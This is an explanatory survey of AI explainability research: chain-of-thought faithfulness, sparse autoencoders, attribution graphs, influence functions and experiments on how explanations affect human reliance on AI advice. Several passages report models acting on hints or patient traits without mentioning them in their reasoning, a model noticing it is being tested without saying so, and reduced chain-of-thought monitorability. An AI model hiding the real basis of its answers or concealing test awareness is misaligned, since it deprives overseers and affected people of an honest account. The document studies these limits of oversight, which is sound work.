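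Researchers tested three small models on questions that included a hint. The models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. The researchers then replaced the reasoning text in those cases with three dots, taking a changed answer as a sign that the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. When the models answered each question 16 times, one mentioned a professor's hint at least once for nearly 90% of questions, while the other two stayed below 50%. Repetition barely increased mentions of hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

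The result with repeated attempts is less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentions a hint with a probability of only 13.4% each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ ≈ 0.90

Such a model would omit the hint in about seven out of eight explanations, and a person who contests a decision usually gets one.

Tests that remove or alter the reasoning text also have problems. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one such measure with human judgements of which texts were faithful. Given one faithful and one unfaithful text, the measure scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when some steps are missing, so removing them doesn't change its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of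 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also points out that training a model to score well on one measure may not improve its score on another.

Zaman and Srivastava's distinction still holds. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure as a shortcut, in which the hint affects the answer directly and bypasses the reasoning text. But a hint can also change the reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned in the text. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that this happens. In the loan example, religion may similarly have affected how much weight the model gave the debt ratio. The stated reason would then be real but incomplete, and would omit the part that mattered most for an appeal.

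### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may be more informative on difficult tasks. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but if it has to work through a problem in its chain of thought, that work should be visible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in its 2025 paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It gave models mathematics questions that they had failed in all 10 previous attempts, along with clues that took some work to understand. One clue was an email exchange that gave the answer as the solution to a puzzle plus four. A model that then got the question right had almost certainly used the clue.

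METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have understood the clue without a chain of thought. The text plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs. A separate language model, which was given the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

This standard is lower than the one in the original hint test. In METR's illustrative example, a model says the clue's numbers came from a dream and then adds them up correctly. The text counts as faithful because it shows the arithmetic, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. An engineer looking for cheating would still notice that the working does not solve the original problem. Someone reviewing a loan refusal based on a debt ratio would have no such gap to notice.

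More recent models behave similarly. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When given a simple hint toward a wrong answer, every model chose that answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose the answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint usually wrote out the calculation. Some models wrote out the steps even for some complex hints they could have worked out silently. Dhoot warns that this is a habit that further training could remove. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its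 new Astra model*.

A chain of thought may also omit important factors even when the model needs it to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model to choose among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They kept cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. For each fact, they ran the model about 1,000 times with the fact and 1,000 times without it. For example, if the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex and 40% without it, sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers in the runs that included it, since the 10-point difference is a fifth of 50.

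In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never cited either as a factor. The researchers also took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added the patient's sex at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7% of the full effect, which suggests that sex mostly acted by changing the reasoning. The method can't identify which individual diagnoses either detail influenced. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the strongest systems.

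These findings are compatible with METR's. METR's models wrote about the clue because they had to work it out. The diagnosis was difficult, but the model could take the patient's sex into account without calculating or writing anything about it. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to appear reliably in the chain of thought only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process it. Sex, religion and postcode rarely need that much work, so reading the chain of thought is a poor way to find out whether they affected a decision.

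## Inspection of the inside of large networks

If a patient's sex changes a model's diagnosis, it also changes numbers inside the model, even when the written reasoning does not mention it. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these numbers, called activations, for every unit and every token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the activations represent and how they combine into an answer.

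The simplest way to inspect a network is to pick one unit and collect the inputs that raise its value. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to image networks in which some units respond only to curves. Such units seem to be rare in large language models, where a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. A complete record of the units' values is therefore a long list of numbers, most of which have no single meaning.

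### How a network stores more concepts than it has units

The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent a concept by a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across many units, and it can fit in more directions than it has units. (Researchers call these concepts "features" too, but they are not inputs like the entries on a loan form.)

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours and two units. Red is the pair of values (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, they point 120 degrees apart. The first unit has the value −0.5 for both green and blue, so nobody can tell from that unit alone which one is present. To read a colour back, multiply its two numbers by the two stored values, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero:

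| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single colour is recovered exactly, and two together are each recovered at half strength. All three together cancel out, so the result is the same as for no colour. The arrangement works only if few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of text, since a letter about a missed payment, for example, rarely mentions unrelated subjects.

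Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

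A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so larger networks have room for far more concepts. Far fewer concepts can be present at once. In a simplified model where each concept is either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a network with well-spread directions can always tell which concepts are on, as long as the number of them is below a limit that grows with the square root of the number of units. Both papers study idealised networks, and some concepts in real networks seem to have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

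### Separating the concepts again

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes in a list of activations, *x*, and turns it into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. From *z* it then rebuilds an approximation of the original activations, *x̂*. Training minimises

loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the entries of z

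The first term encourages an accurate copy. The second penalizes the use of entries in *z*, much as the search for short rule lists penalizes each rule, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each entry of *z* comes to represent one concept, and researchers read the texts that raise the entry most to decide what to name it.

In the colour example, the stored values (⅓, 0) could come from a dark red with one third of full red, or from a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Both reproduce the values exactly, but with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.03 for the dark red and 0.23 for the salmon, so training favours the dark red. If the colour was really salmon, the autoencoder identifies the wrong colour despite reproducing the values perfectly.

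Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model against which to check an autoencoder's results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common concepts but missed the rare ones, which is worrying for anyone who wants to detect an unusual reason for a refusal, such as membership of a small religion.

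Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. On a standard score for how interpretable the entries are, these constrained versions reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether editing an entry changes the intended fact and nothing else, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are the model's own, although the results do not prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

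In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether their autoencoders, despite their flaws, were useful for a practical task. They used them to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the training examples. They compared the results with those of a linear probe, a score computed directly from the activations and trained on labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder entry could not fit even its training examples. One based on about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

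The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not call them useless. The entries had helped it notice that harmful and harmless examples in its data were formatted differently, such as in whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have relied on those differences. Even this advantage may be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar results from simpler methods. Autoencoders have also done worse than simpler methods at controlling models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of steering a model into a chosen language. A direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while one taken from an autoencoder scored 42.3.

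A serious limit of probes is that they cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect. If a bank trained a probe to detect an applicant's religion from a model's activations and it succeeded, the bank would know that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model used it to decide.

### Tracing one answer

To find out what a model used, researchers have to trace how one concept affects the next. An attribution graph shows these effects for a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) first trains a replacement for the network's ordinary layers of units. As in an autoencoder, most of the replacement's entries are zero, but it learns to predict the layers' output instead of copying their contents. In an 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of a set of test prompts that excluded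 easy ones.

For a particular prompt, the researchers then add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong, so that the two models agree exactly. They also freeze attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Each effect is now a simple product:

strength of arrow = value of the first entry × weight connecting it to the second

If an entry for "Texas" has the value 2 and its connection to an entry for "say Austin" has the weight 0.6, the arrow between them has a strength of 1.2, the product of the two. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of the strengths of the arrows pointing to it. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of entries by a factor of 10 and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of entries and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and people group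 the entries by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed that "Dallas" entries raised "Texas" entries, which combined with "capital" entries to favour "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path between "Dallas" and "Austin", so the weaker explanation that the model had memorised a link between them was also partly right.

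The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its account on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" entries, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" entries with "California" entries, it answered "Sacramento". People need specific, disputable steps like this to object to a system's reasoning. However, the edit lasts only while the researchers apply it, and the model learns nothing from it.

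In a similar medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver results, and the model proposed asking about visual disturbances. Entries for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not named in the prompt, linked her symptoms to this question. With those entries suppressed, the model instead proposed asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a textbook case and that their tools do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

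The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model computes. The correction terms have no interpretation. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information passed from one word to another but not why the model drew on the first word. In a loan file of several pages, the reason the model used one line and ignored the next could be most of the explanation.

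Experiments that edit the model are the best check on a graph, but they can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the answer by activating a dormant pathway, so it identified a route that the model had not used. Conversely, suppressing a concept that the model did use may change nothing if a second pathway carries the same information.

### Why circuits are hard to find

A circuit is a small part of a network that performs some task. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find one, in the same way that Barceló and colleagues analysed sufficient reasons. The task is to find a set of units, within a size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input when the rest of the network is removed. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to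 match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is probably harder. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

A circuit that matches the network on every example in a test set can still differ from it on the next input, and checking that the two match on all possible inputs may be infeasible.

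It is easier to find a working circuit and one unit that it needs. A computer can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The units present just before the change form a working circuit, and the last unit removed is essential to it. This method is fast, but the circuit may contain thousands of units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search programs succeed because they solve something like this easier problem. Their proofs concern the worst case, but the researchers see little evidence so far that trained networks have a structure that makes the search easier.

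### From an output back to the training data

One could also explain an output by finding the training examples responsible for it. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Repeating a two-month training run for each of billions of documents is impractical, so researchers use influence functions to estimate how the output would change.

Take a model that predicts the same number, *w*, for everyone. Its four training cases have the outcomes 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the squared loss is lowest when *w* is 3. The estimated effect of removing one case is

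change in w ≈ slope of that case's loss ÷ (number of cases × curvature)

where the curvature measures how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as *w* changes. For the case with the outcome 4, the slope is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 and the curvature is 2, so the estimate is −2 ÷ (4 × 2) = −0.25. Retraining without that case would give *w* = 2.67, a change of −0.33. The estimate improves as the data grow, but the effect shrinks: among a million cases, removing this one would move *w* by about a millionth.

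In a network, the curvature is a table with one row and one column for each weight. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, it would have about 2.6 trillion trillion entries, so researchers must approximate it heavily. They also need the slope for each training example they consider. Computing it for the whole training set takes roughly as much computation as pre-training the model, so they usually search a sample or a preselected set of documents. The formula also assumes that retraining would end near the old weights, which is doubtful for deep networks because of the sensitivity behind learning opacity.

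The main problem is that most outputs have no small set of sources in the training data, and better approximations would not change that. If ten thousand passages associate missed payments with default, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might change a great deal. In 2023, Anthropic researchers estimated influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was spread over many passages. Text that a model has memorised word for word is an exception, because it may come from a few copies of one document.

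A lender that predicts from a weighted average of past borrowers can name the borrowers who had the most weight, but one that uses a large language model could give an applicant only a long list of web pages, each with a tiny estimated effect. The applicant could not correct those pages and would gain nothing by showing that one was wrong.

### What laboratories do with these tools

Laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier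 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may catch less misbehaviour.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, show how this works in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability. By April 2026, the card for Claude Mythos Preview had a section on the model's internals that covered large-scale monitoring of activations during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that section, lists autoencoder entries with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Sparse autoencoders therefore remain in use for searching large numbers of transcripts, where a false lead takes some of an investigator's time but does not decide anyone's case.

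*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in sentences. The method trains one copy of a language model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. They also revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model had inferred from context.

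The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but training rewards only how well they help rebuild the activations, not whether they are true. A fluent description can be as misleading as a fluent chain of thought, so the researchers confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

### A refused applicant and an auditor

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and refuses a woman who suspects that her religion counted against her. If the application states her religion, the bank can run the model several times with that line and several times without it. This takes less work than inspecting the model's internals and answers her question more directly.

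Inspection could help if the application does not state the applicant's religion. The model might infer it from a donation on a bank statement, her name and the school she attended, and deleting any one of these clues would leave the others. A specialist could look inside the model for a direction that represents her religion, suppress it and see whether the decision changes. If it does, and suppressing unrelated directions just as strongly does not change the decision, she has real evidence of discrimination. If the decision stays the same, she has only weak evidence that the bank did not discriminate, because the specialist may have found the wrong direction or missed another way her religion affects the decision.

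She is unlikely to get even that today. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet cannot itself see the model's activations. It could see those of an open model such as Kimi K3, but it would still need tools that work on that model and people who know how to use them. The tracing methods also work on one token at a time and have had their clearest successes with short prompts, but her file may be many pages long.

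A researcher who audits the same model has an easier task. If a quarter of the graphs are informative, 400 test cases yield about 100 leads, and the researcher can check each by altering applications and running the model again. One lead may be a factor that nobody thought to test, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. The woman has only one case, so she would have a three-in-four chance of learning nothing useful from her graph. She would probably gain more from a regulator with access to the bank's model and the power to make the bank reconsider past refusals.

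## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

In courts, banks and hospitals, a model often only gives advice and a person makes the decision. An explanation could protect an applicant before any appeal by helping the official notice that the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this in many experiments where participants judge cases with known answers. One group sees only the advice, another also sees an explanation, and the researchers compare how often each group is right.

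### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the advice, so they ask for a first judgement, show the advice and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) defines four possible outcomes when the first judgement and the advice conflict.

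Suppose an official approves or refuses 100 benefit claims. Alone she would get 70 right, and the model gets 80 right. Both are right about 56 claims and wrong about 6, and nobody can tell from these whether the advice influenced her. The other 38 might turn out as follows:

| Outcome | First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
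| Correct self-reliance | right | wrong | unchanged | 10 | 2 |
| Over-reliance | right | wrong | changed | 4 | 12 |
| Correct AI reliance | wrong | right | changed | 12 | 22 |
| Incorrect self-reliance | wrong | right | unchanged | 12 | 2 |

The official gets 56 + 10 + 12 = 78 claims right with advice alone and 56 + 2 + 22 = 80 with explanations. The explanations raise her total by two but triple her over-reliance, and twelve claimants now receive a wrong decision on claims she had first judged correctly. She would also get 80 right by copying the model every time.

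Two ratios reveal the problem:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

An ideal decision-maker would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the example, explanations raise relative AI reliance from 50% to 92% but lower relative self-reliance from 71% to 14%.

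Explanations can improve accuracy even if they do nothing to help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose they make people agree with the model more often, by the same amount *a* whether the advice is right or wrong. If a share *p* of the advice is right, the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions changes by

p × a − (1 − p) × a = (2p − 1) × a

If people agree with the AI's advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 6 points when 80% of the advice is right, stays the same when 50% is right, and falls by 4 points when 30% is right.

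Real experiments show similar trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, since the drop in self-reliance could have been anywhere from 1% to 25%.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. They found that changes to the system, such as adding explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five, and no explicit effect in six. They also warn against using trust ratings instead, because people can trust a system highly without noticing when it is wrong.

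### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to choose the right category. It used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' accuracy varies. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, a value of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

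In the first comparison, which covered about 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who decided unaided, by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). The advice alone could have produced the whole gain, so this result does not show that the explanations helped.

In the second comparison, with 7,706 participants, both groups received AI advice, but only one also received explanations. The difference was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), or less than one percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice rather than the explanations.

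Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated the risk of bias as low in seventeen studies, of some concern in twelve and high in four. Common problems included unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants after assignment. The estimated effect of explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk studies but 0.05 in the low-risk ones, which is not reliably different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit of explained advice over no advice did not depend on weak studies. It was 0.62 in the low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

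The three types of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect, which was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attributions was reliably above zero. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

An average near zero could result from large benefits in some studies and large harms in others. In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of 0.07 but predicted that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's larger collection, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation, and removing them left the average at 0.10. Benefits and harms can still cancel out within a study, as in the benefit claims example, because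 overall accuracy combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

People who decide with AI advice can also do worse than the model would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. If accuracy is all that matters, this supports letting a proven model decide alone where it outperforms people.

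### Experiments in which some of the advice was wrong

In many early experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the participants. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In such studies, explanations may have helped only by making people copy the AI more often.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

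On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's advice and a number for its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, their accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, where most of the AI's mistakes were easy for people to spot, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

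The highlights came from LIME, whose explanations may be unfaithful, so a readable model might work better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of either two or eight features. The two versions gave the same predictions on the apartments used to compare them. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

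People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this price than people who did not, even though the weights described the model exactly and $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment should have looked suspicious. The researchers had used the same weights to find apartments the model would misprice, but seeing them did not help participants notice the error while they were busy estimating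 a price.

Professionals can be misled too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to receive AI advice with or without explanations. The clinicians used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure. The advice came from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. The explanations were based on the X-ray image.

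Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The advice changed it by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Source of the advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the lost points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

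More recent experiments give similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ordinary-language explanations of AI advice based on several kinds of data. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations increased agreement about equally for right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

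Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 doctors diagnose 40 patients each with the help of a conversational AI that explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how long the doctors took, how hard they found the task and how much they trusted the AI, but not how often they were right. They were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, which left little room for any format to improve accuracy. Since every doctor received explanations, the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

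### Why explanations may not expose errors

One possible reason is information overload. A person studying a model's weights has less attention for the case and may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. Those who were warned made estimates further from the model's predicted price, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the least accurate estimates, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

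People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. This would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice because the machine seems superior. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite research in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. The links were weak, and people who already trusted the AI may simply have been more willing to use its explanations.

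For the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each wrong option in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones, so readers could not tell them apart by the quality of the writing. Officials face the same difficulty with a language model, which can write a fluent justification for either refusing or granting the same loan.

The AI may also make the same errors as the people it advises. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of a model whose training data contained too many dengue cases. People tend to give too little weight to how rare a disease is, and the two biases reinforced each other. With a model trained on balanced data, participants became better over time at judging when to rely on the advice.

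Following advice can also be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose a participant earns 30 cents for each right answer and the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. Checking every answer and correcting every error would earn an extra 6 cents per case on average, which may not be worth a minute's work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. On this view, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as solving the problem alone.

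### Designs that helped

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory by asking people to find the true exit of a maze from four options. An AI recommended one of the exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighted path did not reduce over-reliance in easy and medium mazes. It did reduce over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, because following a marked path took much less work than searching for one. Easier explanations reduced over-reliance more than difficult ones, such as a long list of directions in words. Higher payments for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

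Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer, and they list 29 experimental results to support this. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI did better than the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others they did not. In the remaining three they did, but advice with a confidence score and no explanation achieved the same. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld built the theory to fit results they already knew, so new experiments would be a stronger test.

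They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for this purpose. An unbroken path through a maze proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it, and that is enough for a person who only needs the right answer. But an applicant who wants to know whether her religion changed the decision needs an explanation that reflects how the AI actually reached it.

In many high-stakes decisions, people cannot check a model's answer the way they can check a path through a maze. No explanation can let a parole board verify today that a prisoner will reoffend within five years. But an official can check individual facts that the model flags, such as a missed payment in an account record or an overlooked document in a benefit claim. Debate between two AI systems is another attempt to make answers easier to check.

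Asking people to judge a case first also seems to help. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights no longer did worse on the unusual apartments. They may have been more likely to notice the extra bathrooms because they had first looked at each apartment on its own. Their own estimate also gave them a starting point other than the model's price.

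*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they can accept the advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. They mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and participants tended to prefer and trust the designs that helped them least. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the designs made people reject more of the correct advice. An agency that introduced them would have to check how often people wrongly accept recommendations and how often they wrongly reject them, since reducing the first error could increase the second.

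Showing people arguments for another answer has had less success. Bansal and colleagues gave an explanation for only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and added one for the next most likely answer when it was not. People agreed less often with the uncertain advice, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because people who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

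### From online tasks to real decisions

Most of this evidence comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Experts may make different mistakes. According to research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice. Explanations that make people agree with the AI more often might therefore help senior doctors but harm trainees.

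Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of clinicians and called this field "methodologically fragile". In several of the studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better decisions. Attributions such as heat maps were more often associated with better opinions of the system, and their link to decisions was less clear.

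The choice of cases can also determine the result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the AI advice in the experiment was correct. Participants therefore could not over-rely on the AI, and anything that made them agree with it would have improved their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend also testing incorrect advice.

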